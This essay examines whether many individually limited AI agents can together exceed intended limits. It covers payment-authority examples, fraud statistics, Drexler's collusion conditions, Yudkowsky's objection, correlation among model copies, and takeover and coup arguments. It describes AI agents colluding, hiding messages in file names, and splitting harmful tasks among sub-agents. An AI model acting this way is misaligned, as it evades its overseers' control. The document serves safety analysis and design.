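# Whether many individually bounded AI agents can add up to unbounded power

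## What limits on AI agents are, and how they might add up

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, using software tools, accounts or messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, which chooses a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and chooses again. Companies usually restrict what each agent may do. A customer-service agent, for example, might be allowed to look up any order but refund only those under $50. AI safety researchers have not settled whether such restrictions also limit what many agents can do together, and their work on the question draws on older research in computer security, economics, law and political history.

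Agents often work in groups. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for companies by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the common arrangements: a chain in which each agent's output feeds the next, a supervisor that calls on specialists, and a swarm whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Some systems also start new agents, called sub-agents, without a person's involvement, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

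### Agents, instances and permissions

An instance is one running copy of a model. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) says that each instance has its own state, memory and history of interactions, so a copy becomes a separate instance as soon as it starts to run. Many instances can share the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. One agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

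Counting agents is harder than counting staff. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and they ask whether the household then has one agent or eighteen. The answer affects how limits work, because a spending limit on each instance would let the household spend eighteen times as much, while a limit on the whole household would keep the total the same. Instances can also affect one another without exchanging messages, for example by drawing on the same bank account, as described in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024).

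A permission is an action on a resource that a system will let an agent perform, such as reading one folder or moving money out of one account. Having a permission is different from having someone's authority to use it for a given purpose. An agent with access to the customer list may read it to answer a complaint, but reading it to compile a list for a competitor is a violation. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) takes its title from this difference, which was recognised in access control long before language models.

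Delegation means passing a task, and some authority with it, from one agent or person to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", rules about which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging whether another agent deserves trust. The Australian Signals Directorate wants delegations to carry an expiry time and a record of the whole chain of grants, and it would bar agents from changing their own privileges.

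### What companies cap

A per-agent cap limits what one instance may do, spend or access, and how long it may run. There are five types of cap in use, and most deployments combine them.

Caps on tools are the bluntest limit, since an agent with no payment tool cannot pay. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a general web search because it already has current software documentation. A tool can also be restricted, for example to reading a database but not writing to it. Caps on data limit which records the tools can reach, so a calendar agent might be allowed to see only the meetings of the person who asked. Caps on money set a spending ceiling or require a person's approval for any payment above a fixed amount. Caps on running time include credentials that expire when the job ends and rate limits that interrupt long tasks.

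Caps on communication limit which other agents and outside systems an agent can contact. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version built on seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can reach). An agent starts with no connection to any tool or other agent, and the designers then add the connections its task needs, one at a time.

How a company enforces a cap matters as much as where it sets the cap. A written instruction not to use a tool works only if the model complies, whereas an access control makes the tool unavailable. IMDA recommends access controls where feasible and warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions.

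### The standing advice

Official advice on agents is based on least privilege, a rule from the 1970s that each agent or person gets only the permissions its task needs. In 2026 an international meeting of scientists in Singapore produced a consensus on AI safety, with a companion report on agents that puts least privilege first among ten principles. The report's version is stricter than the traditional one. An agent should have only the capabilities it needs for its current task and context, these should change as the task changes, and any wider access should need explicit approval. Under this version, an agent that has finished reading invoices and begun writing a summary should lose access to the invoice system.

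The national cyber agencies agree, calling strict adherence to least privilege critical. For now, they would confine agents to low-risk work on non-sensitive matters. IMDA also concludes that a company should use several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules rather than build one "all-powerful" agent.

Splitting one broad agent into several narrow ones reduces what an attacker gains by taking over any one of them, but it also creates more agents that exchange data and instructions. IMDA warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone would not predict. The Singapore scientists made the stability of multi-agent systems a separate principle for much the same reason. The official bodies therefore treat least privilege as only a starting point for groups, and their advice on groups is much less settled.

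One of IMDA's rules of thumb is that a person should not give an agent more authority than that person holds. This limits each grant of authority but not the total. A manager who may spend $10,000 could give each of forty agents a $10,000 allowance without breaking the rule, and together the agents could spend $400,000.

### The comparison with employees

Companies have long limited what their employees can do. A purchasing clerk with a signing limit of $5,000, for example, cannot commit the firm to a $50,000 contract. The limit applies only to the individual clerk, but firms assume that it also helps to limit their total losses. This assumption is usually reasonable because a firm has a few dozen clerks at most, each works a fixed number of hours, and a clerk who wants to steal more than the limit must find a colleague willing to risk a job and perhaps prison. Many firms also use separation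 of duties, which splits a sensitive action so that no single person can complete it.

A company can give an agent exactly the same signing limit as an employee, but headcount and office hours also limit how much employees can sign for in total. Those limits don't carry over to agents, because the number of instances is a software setting and instances can run around the clock. People disagree about how much this weakens the comparison with employees, and the answer depends partly on whether instances of one model would ever join in something their operator did not want. But even someone who expects perfectly honest agents has to explain what replaces headcount and office hours as a limit on the total.

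### Three meanings of "unbounded"

The claim that limited agents could add up to unbounded power has at least three meanings, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another:

- the group can do what no member may do;
- the group can do what nobody meant to allow;
- the group's power has no fixed ceiling, because it grows with numbers, time or money.

A group of agents can be designed to do things that no member can do alone. In the seL4 system, paying a supplier takes two agents, one to approve the payment and one to make it. Separation of duties produces this kind of joint power whenever it works, so finding it in a system is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

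A single agent can produce an outcome that nobody meant to allow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a run of tool calls by one agent in which each call is authorised but the combined effect exceeds the scope the operator intended. (Privilege escalation in general means gaining a permission, or the effect of one, that was never granted.) A check that examines each call separately will miss it. The damage may be small and strictly limited, as when an agent reveals one employee's salary by combining two files it is allowed to read.

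Growth without a ceiling is the only one of these meanings that a mathematician would call unbounded, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose each instance may spend at most *c* dollars a day, and *n* instances run for *t* days. Their joint spending can reach

*n* × *c* × *t*

and a per-agent cap fixes only *c*. With a cap of $500, twenty instances can spend $10,000 in a day. Two thousand instances over thirty days can spend $30 million, and not one of them has gone over $500 in a day. A total cap, meaning a limit on what all the instances under one model, developer or operator may do or hold together, would fix the product directly. Yet nothing in the sum involves misconduct, or any act that a single instance could not perform. A retailer might run two thousand buying agents, want every purchase they make, and have budgeted for all of it.

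An argument for one meaning therefore does not prove the others. If two agents can jointly leak a file that neither could leak alone, it does not follow that a thousand agents could leak a thousand times as much. The $30 million is also no reason to think that the instances would spend it on a common purpose.

### A payment authority that nobody granted

A hypothetical firm uses three agents to pay its suppliers. Under its rules, the finance manager decides whom the firm pays.

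| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Read invoices that arrive by email; write a payment draft | Approve a draft; contact the bank |
| Checking agent | Compare a draft with its invoice; mark the draft as approved | Write or change a draft; contact the bank |
| Submitting agent | Send approved drafts to the bank, up to $10,000 each | Write, change or approve a draft |

A security reviewer who examines the agents one at a time finds no problem with any of them. Writing a draft or marking it approved moves no money, and the submitting agent can send only what has passed a check.

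Then an invoice for $9,400 arrives from a supplier that does not exist. The drafting agent copies the name, account number and amount into a draft. The checking agent approves the draft because it matches the invoice. The submitting agent sees an approved draft under $10,000 and sends it. The log shows three permitted actions in the right order. The agents did not conspire, and no software failed. By connecting the three agents, the firm had moved the power to decide whom it pays from the finance manager to the agents, and in practice to anyone who could write a plausible invoice. Security engineers call a program in the submitting agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them.

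The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which several agents of limited scope approve payments and one payment turns out to be wrong. It is concerned that investigators struggle to establish which agent or design choice caused the error, because the approval came from a chain of small decisions.

The flaw in the constructed firm is easy to repair. In the seL4 design, an agent checks each invoice against the firm's own records of orders and receipts, so a false invoice would fail unless somebody had also forged an order. Using three agents gives little protection unless the checker has information that the drafter did not supply. The protection is also weaker if agents can choose who approves their requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis observing that a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing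 through each other."

Together, the three agents have done something that none of them may do alone and that nobody meant to allow, but their power is still limited. If the bank caps payments from the account at $40,000 a day, the thief can collect on four such invoices and the bank rejects the fifth. The possible loss rises only if the firm expands the arrangement. If it runs thirty copies of the team on thirty accounts, each with its own $40,000 daily cap, the firm could lose $1.2 million a day, and more with every account it adds.

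### Routes to greater power, and four views

The payment team gained its authority on the day the firm switched it on. A group of agents might also gain power later, through coordination, accumulation or persuasion. Coordination means that instances act together, either by exchanging messages or because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. It is called collusion when agents cooperate toward an end that their deployers did not authorise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents, each handling only a part. Accumulation means that small grants add up. Permissions accumulate when a company grants them more often than it withdraws them, a pattern known as privilege creep, and money can accumulate too. Persuasion means getting around a limit through somebody who is not subject to it. *Risks and Controls for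 Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen between machines: an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. A person with the right password can make the same mistake or agree to help for pay.

There are roughly four views on whether limits on individual agents also limit what they can do together. The first is that they do, because a harmful act that needs several agents gives a company several chances to stop it. Others reply that copies of one model are unlike separate employees, since a flaw or inclination in one is likely to be present in all of them. A third view is that people will willingly hand over power because agents are useful, so the danger could arise without any agent exceeding its limits. The fourth is that coordination takes effort and agents meet resistance from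 the outside world, so their combined power is limited even if nobody sets a limit on it.

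## The case that limits on each agent also limit the whole

People who think that limits on single agents also limit the group usually start from how firms handle money. A firm cannot know which of its employees would steal, so it separates their duties. One clerk orders goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the supplier. Large payments may also need two signatures, and independent auditors check the records later. The firm does not have to trust any one clerk, as long as it is fairly confident that the three will not steal together.

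Supporters apply the same reasoning to AI. If a company splits a task among agents with narrow permissions, one bad agent can do only limited harm and the others have a chance to catch it. Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods*, an essay in favour of this approach, argues that it would make alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, a "constitutional problem of institutional design". On this view, a company should not rely only on its agents being good, just as it does not rely only on its employees being good people.

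### What fraud cases show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys examiners every two years about people who defraud the organisations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Losses were much higher when several people took part:

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
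|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Supporters can point to the first row, where a person acting alone usually takes far less than a group, which is what separation of duties should achieve. Organisations that check on their staff also lose less to fraud. The median loss was $84,000 where managers regularly reviewed accounts and transactions, and $186,000 where they did not. With surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000, compared with $149,000 without them, and the typical fraud was detected after 8 months instead of 16.

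The other two rows show that collusion is the weak point. Nearly half of the frauds involved more than one person, and ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls together. Losses were also higher when the accomplice was a customer or supplier than when it was another employee, so a firm cannot deal with collusion by watching only its own staff.

These figures don't measure how well separation of duties works. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated, so the survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and thefts that the controls prevented. Larger schemes may also need more people, in which case the added people may not be what raised the losses. Two people took slightly more than twice as much as one, which is roughly what two separate thieves would have taken. ACFE combines all groups of three or more, so its figures don't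 show whether the loss per person keeps rising as groups grow.

Firms also rely on people who report what they see. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. A company that replaces its clerks with agents loses these informants, unless it builds agents that will report one another.

### Drexler's division of the work

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the best-known version of this idea for advanced AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each built for particular tasks, with no single agent in charge of everything. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument and divides any large project into four kinds of work:

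- **Proposing.** AI models compete to write plans and to criticise them.
- **Choosing.** People pick a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
- **Executing.** Specialised agents carry out separate parts of the plan and compete on reliability, cost and speed.
- **Overseeing.** Other AI systems check budgets, progress and compliance with the law. They report to people, who can change the plan.

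Suppose a city wants a flood barrier, and one of the models proposing designs has a hidden bias toward a certain contractor. It can write that contractor into its plan, but it cannot award the contract or pay for it. Rival models gain by pointing out that the price is too high, and the city council then chooses. If the contractor wins anyway, a separate system compares its bills with the work on site.

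Drexler calls this arrangement an "agency architecture", using "agency" to mean an organisation, such as a space agency. He thinks it could reach superhuman ability, yet "neither the parts nor the whole amount to 'a superintelligent AI'".

### When AI systems would find it hard to collude

The proposers, advisers and overseers could work together against the people they serve. Drexler argues that whether they collude depends on circumstances, most of which designers control. He listed five pairs of conditions in 2019 and later added a sixth, on communication.

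| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems are involved | Many systems are involved |
| Defectors | It can succeed without everyone | It fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and goals | They have different histories or opposing goals |
| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows only through a few fixed channels |
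| Repetition | They decide repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little of what the others do |
| Shared knowledge | They all know that the conditions above hold | They lack shared knowledge of facts that matter for strategy |

Drexler thinks designers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Anyone who wants good answers will ask several different systems and have others look for mistakes. Applying a fixed model to each problem, with no memory of earlier ones, gives more consistent results and turns each problem into a single decision. He concludes that adding more systems, even untrustworthy ones, "can improve rather than degrade safety".

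Having many systems protects against a plot only if the plot needs most of them to join. Suppose any three agents could steal from a company. Ten agents contain 120 possible groups of three, while a thousand agents contain more than 166 million. One reader objected to Drexler on similar grounds, pointing out that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because plotters in a large circle can more easily find enough allies. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that designers can make AI systems differ on purpose. His answer works best if a single objection is enough to stop a plan, but under that rule one faulty critic could block all the work.

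The agents that companies use also differ from the systems Drexler had in mind. His list first appeared in an argument about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can answer one question and keep no record of it, but a coding agent may work for hours, keep notes, read other agents' messages and see the results of its actions. That puts it in the left-hand column for both communication and repetition. Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody designed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used file names to run a hidden message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

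### Agents with deliberate limits

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents more like current ones. It defines an agent as bounded, relative to a set of goals, when limits on its information, design, resources or possible actions prevent it from achieving all those goals perfectly, or make achieving them take substantial resources. A calculator does arithmetic about as well as anything could, but it cannot prove a theorem, so it is bounded relative to mathematics as a whole.

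The same limit can affect two agents differently. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that looks up stored positions with one that calculates ahead. Extra memory improves the first program, while extra computing time during a game improves only the second. A designer therefore has to know which resource an agent's ability depends on before limiting the agent.

Every real agent is bounded under this definition, since none has endless memory or time. Hyland and colleagues propose choosing the bounds deliberately and connecting the agents through interfaces that people can inspect. They accept that some useful abilities are also dangerous, and for these they recommend separating "knowledge from authority, planning from execution, access from communication, and proposal from approval".

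An electricity company could give one agent detailed knowledge of how the grid can fail, so it can plan maintenance, but no control over any switch. A second agent would operate the switches, know little about the grid as a whole, and accept only instructions that an engineer had approved. An attacker who took over one agent would gain the expertise or the control, but not both.

Hyland and colleagues also argue that people know much more about running institutions than about steering one very large model. A company can read the messages between agents, whereas the internal workings of a large model are hard to interpret. They expect a system of many agents to have less general ability for the same amount of computing, and they would still use a single general agent for some tasks.

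Whether limits on each agent also limit the group depends on how the agents' abilities combine. Suppose that a group is only as good at each skill as its best member, and that serious harm requires great skill at one particular thing. Keeping every agent below the dangerous level would then keep a group of any size below it too. Hyland and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two agents can complete a task together without crossing a safety boundary. They add that real abilities may combine in other ways, and that several limited resources may together be enough for unsafe behaviour. Nobody yet has a general method for predicting which combinations are safe.

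For this reason they call it "insufficient" to examine only each agent's abilities and goals, and want tests and safeguards for the group as well. So one of the most developed defences of bounded agents does not claim that limits on each agent are enough alone.

### The agent that assigns the work

Many groups of agents have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the pieces to others. It may need to know a lot about the whole project. If it also has unrestricted access to information and tools, Hyland and colleagues admit, the design has "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level", meaning a single system with broad abilities and authority. Such an orchestrator could give each of the other agents a harmless-looking piece of a harmful task, without needing to persuade them to collude.

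The fraud survey offers a rough human parallel. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, a median of 23 months compared with 8. Some of those executives had accomplices, so the figures do not isolate the effect of authority, but they are a reason for firms to worry about the people who direct the work as well as about groups of clerks.

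Hyland and colleagues suggest several remedies. An orchestrator could be allowed only to route tasks, under rules that others can inspect. Several independent orchestrators could check one another, and people could take over when a decision affects safety. Each remedy adds more parts to coordinate, and Hyland and colleagues expect that some systems will need several layers of limited orchestrators.

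A central system can also have a narrower job than directing the work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, describes a "governor" that enforces a budget for the whole group and stops the work when something goes wrong. A governor that can only stop work has less power than an orchestrator. However, the survey warns that strong central controls may introduce single points of failure. An attacker who disabled the governor would remove the shared limit from every agent at once.

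### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, disputed Drexler's argument in a 2022 exchange. He asked readers to imagine twenty systems, all much smarter than the people who had set them against one another. If all twenty would do better by cooperating, he argued, people should not count on preventing it, because the systems may think of a way to cooperate that no person considered.

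Yudkowsky argued that two AI systems could both gain by taking control from people and dividing the resources, even if their goals were unrelated. They could reach such a deal by predicting each other's reasoning, but people could not predict that reasoning well enough to take part. Two systems with exactly opposite goals might refuse to cooperate, but he doubted that current training methods could produce such a pair.

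Drexler replied that this picture assumes unified minds, each with its own goals and a stake in the future. He regards intelligence as how well a system performs a task, so a system could design bridges better than any engineer without caring who governs the city. His example was the large language model, which learns to predict text and can imitate many characters without having any of their lasting goals. He also argued that his critics had a harder task than they realised, because he needed only to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, while anyone who dismissed the whole approach had to show that none could.

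Drexler had already answered a more extreme version of the objection in 2019, in which superintelligent systems infer from very little information that others like them exist and decide to collude without communicating. He replied that systems this capable would also infer that they faced judges and competitors unlike themselves and that deception was risky.

Drexler's reply to Yudkowsky is strongest for systems that finish one limited task and stop. It is weaker for the agents that companies were using in 2026, which can pursue a task through many steps and adjust their plans. But Yudkowsky's argument requires systems to have a stake in what happens after the task, and pursuing a task does not by itself give them one. The two men therefore disagree less about game theory than about what kind of systems developers will build. One commenter took a position between them, finding Drexler convincing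 about large, carefully designed groups but expecting two very capable systems with no other constraints to collude.

Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could achieve before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answered that they could design and test defences, which would leave later systems less room to do harm.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that AI systems that watch for deception have to reason about other minds and how to deceive them, abilities he considered especially dangerous. He would have preferred a single system that thought only about one engineering problem. A company that follows Drexler's plan cannot avoid this problem, because at least some of the overseers must be good at recognising tricks.

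### Drexler's concession about copies

Another participant in the exchange pointed out that copies of the same model might have no reason to betray one another. Drexler agreed that copies need separate treatment. They give the same answer to the same input, so if one answer is deceptive, all of them are. Their deceptive answers to different questions might also support one another. He said that for some purposes a designer has to treat many copies as one source of information. Under that rule, approvals of a payment by ten copies count as one approval.

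Drexler thought that some restrictions would still work on copies. Copies that cannot exchange messages cannot coordinate on anything that depends on new information, and without a shared clock they would struggle to synchronise their actions. Auditors can also save a copy of a system and rerun it under different conditions to see how its behaviour changes. He would use different systems rather than copies for roles such as proposer and critic.

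Agents built on models from two different developers may still fail together. Hyland and colleagues note that shared training data, common tools and imitation can all cause this, and that extra checkers multiply a system's protection only if they fail independently.

### What the view needs in order to succeed

Limits on each agent limit the group only if the company divides the work so that every serious harm requires several agents to go wrong separately. The hypothetical payment team did not meet this condition, because one false invoice got past all three agents. A checker needs its own information and preferably a different model from the one that wrote the draft.

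The company also has to control the connections between agents, including shared files and accounts where they could leave messages. One checker's objection must be enough to stop a dangerous action. No orchestrator, administrator or agent should be able to change these arrangements alone, since anyone who can rewrite the permissions can undo the separation.

These conditions deal with collusion and error, but they do not limit total spending when thousands of honest agents each have an allowance. Drexler's design partly solves this by attaching the budget to a plan people have chosen. If a city approves $2 million for a flood barrier and the payment system enforces that budget, the limit is the same whether forty agents work on it or four thousand. The city could still overspend by approving too many plans, so somebody has to add up the budgets, and the people who approve the plans need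 enough time to understand them.

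## The case that copies of one model are unlike separate employees

A clerk who wants to cheat a firm with divided duties has to find accomplices, and most colleagues would refuse or report the clerk. People who think the employee comparison fails point out that this protection depends on the colleagues being different people. A hundred agents running on the same weights share the tendencies training gave them, so a flaw that makes one willing to join a harmful scheme probably makes the others willing too. A company can also start more copies for the price of the computing, and copies can exchange information much faster than people can. Drexler himself listed similarity and open communication among the conditions that make collusion easier.

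### The arithmetic of willing accomplices

Suppose a scheme needs ten participants, and each of a firm's 100 employees has a 1% chance of being willing to join. If each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's, the chance that exactly *k* of them are willing is

C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 100. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000000076, or 8 in 100 million. On average the firm has one willing employee, and one is far too few.

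If 100 copies of one model replace the staff, and there is a 1% chance that the model is willing to join, the average number of willing agents is still one. But there is now a 99% chance that none are willing and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The chance that at least ten are willing is therefore 1 in 100, about 130,000 times as high as for the employees.

Nobody knows whether copies would really share such a disposition. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that they do, and a 95% chance that they are as independent as the employees. The chance of ten willing agents is then

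0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.000000076 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Someone who wanted to ignore that term would have to be extremely confident that the copies differ, because it remains the larger of the two until the chance of a shared disposition falls below about 1 in 130,000.

The result depends heavily on how many participants the scheme needs:

| Participants needed | 100 independent employees | 5% chance of a shared disposition | 100 copies with one disposition |
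|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 7.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.34% | 0.38% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.000008% | 0.05% | 1% |

Copies are safer than people when one agent can do the damage alone. A firm with 100 independent employees probably has at least one potential thief, while a firm with 100 copies probably has none. But separation of duties works by raising the number of people a theft requires. Requiring five participants instead of one cuts the risk from 63% to about a third of one percent for the employees, but does not reduce it for identical copies.

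This simple calculation leaves out context. Copies receive different instructions and see different documents, so a disposition they all share may affect the behavior of only some. Suppose the model has the disposition, but each copy has only a 5% chance of meeting circumstances that trigger it. Ten or more copies would then join about 3% of the time, and the overall risk would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,500. If each copy's chance were 20%, at least ten would almost certainly join, and the risk would again be close to 1 in 100.

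The figures give the chance that enough agents are willing, which is higher than the chance that they succeed, because success also depends on the agents' roles and opportunities. Ten willing agents that can only draft payments cannot approve one, and a willing agent may be unable to contact the others or may never come across anything worth stealing.

The figure for employees is too low, though, because people influence one another. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a firm has become so corrupt that each employee's chance of joining is 10%. The chance of finding ten willing employees is then about 1 in 180, which is higher than the 1 in 2,000 for the copies. People who never meet can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification.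 Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, because people with similar training make similar errors. The case against comparing copies to employees therefore holds only if copies are more alike than colleagues usually are.

### How alike copies are in practice

There is some evidence about shared mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. To express what that correlation costs, Begin and colleagues used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

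*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten agents with a correlation *ρ* of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more barely changes this number, which approaches 1/*ρ* as the group grows, so a thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4. In the experiment, forty copies betting together were no more accurate than one copy answering alone.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.47 before this stage to 0.75 after it. Developers use this training to make models more helpful and better behaved, but it may also make a group of agents less useful as checks on one another.

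These were errors on quiz questions, and most of the models were small. People also tend to miss the same hard questions, so some correlation is to be expected. A shared misconception about history also doesn't mean that two copies would both agree to steal. In the same experiment, a different instruction was enough to reverse the correlation between copies with identical weights. When the researchers told some copies to bet against the truth, the correlation between those copies and the honest ones was −0.33.

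Using different models helps, but only somewhat. Across four families of models, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. A firm that buys its drafting, checking and submitting agents from three suppliers therefore gets fewer than three independent opinions.

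### How many copies a company could run

Headcount limits what a firm's employees can do together, and the best-known argument about copies is that AI has no comparable limit. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) pointed out that training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has trained a model that can do a person's intellectual work can use the same hardware to run a very large number of copies.

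Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 317 million years, which matches Karnofsky's "several hundred million copies for about a year each". That many copies would equal around 6% of the world's working-age population. The result depends on both assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, the same hardware would support about 3 million copies for a year.

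An estimate based on real hardware is lower. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared how much text OpenAI's models could produce in a day with how much they would need to produce to match a day of human work. Its estimate was about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. This covers only tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people. Even so, 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. If each worker could spend up to $100 a day, together they could spend $700 million a day.

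Forecasts for 2027 also account for speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superhuman copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would equal 50 million people thinking at normal speed, although the copies would often have to wait for software and the physical world.

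Karnofsky's conclusion that such a population could defeat humanity also assumes, as he openly states, that the AI systems coordinate with one another against people. He sets aside why they would. Having many copies would make a joint effort more powerful, but not more likely. In a reply, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist also doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers, or that those workers would be useful outside certain kinds of office work.

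### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, imagines Google replacing all its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai depends on reports from some 30,000 of these managers and cannot read most of what the company produces. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central copy would absorb what the others learned, and the copies could exchange the model's internal representations instead of putting their thoughts into words.

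Patel expects such a firm to have no "principal-agent problem", the economists' term for the trouble employers have when the people they hire pursue their own interests. Employers would normally welcome its absence, but employees who report fraud, as many did in the ACFE survey, are part of the friction Patel wants to remove. A manager that is a copy of its boss would tend to find the boss's plan reasonable.

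In a footnote, Patel predicts that the problem would reappear in a more severe form between the AI executives, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do today. The copies might then carry out one another's plans perfectly while the owners no longer knew what those plans were.

Patel is only "25% sure" that firms will work roughly like this, and some details of his account suggest that the copies would resemble separate employees. He expects them to specialise, with one learning to run data centres and another to negotiate contracts. Specialised copies would have different knowledge and perhaps different weights, and they could disagree for the same reasons human departments do.

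### General ability from a patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that a group of limited agents could acquire abilities its members lack. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own.

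Their example is a financial report. One agent assigns jobs to three others and writes the final summary. Of those three, one searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures from them, and the third, which can run code, analyses the trend. None of the four could have produced the report alone, and a network with enough different specialists might be able to handle almost any task.

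The hypothesis is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to keep a group safe by keeping each member below some level of skill. Even if a group is only as good at each skill as its best member, it can be good at many more things than any member is. Tests of single agents would not reveal this. Tomašev and colleagues add that there may be no clear moment at which a patchwork becomes general, and they suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete. (They also propose market rules to keep such networks in check.)

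A patchwork needs agents that differ, but they can still be copies of one model, because developers can give the same weights different tools, data and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be instances of a single base model, which would reduce misalignment within the group, making its members less likely to work against one another. A group can therefore have varied skills and similar dispositions at once. This combination makes it good at legitimate work and would be just as helpful in a harmful scheme, where the agents need different abilities and a reason to cooperate.

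However, the hypothesis is about ability, and a network that can do any task need not have an aim of its own. The hypothesis is also a forecast, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future network much larger than today's.

### Power that no longer needs many people

Copies could also matter because they could replace people who might refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work instead. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the ministries running, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. A general with a loyal AI workforce would depend less on these people.

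Anthropic makes the same argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It tries to address the problem by asking Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

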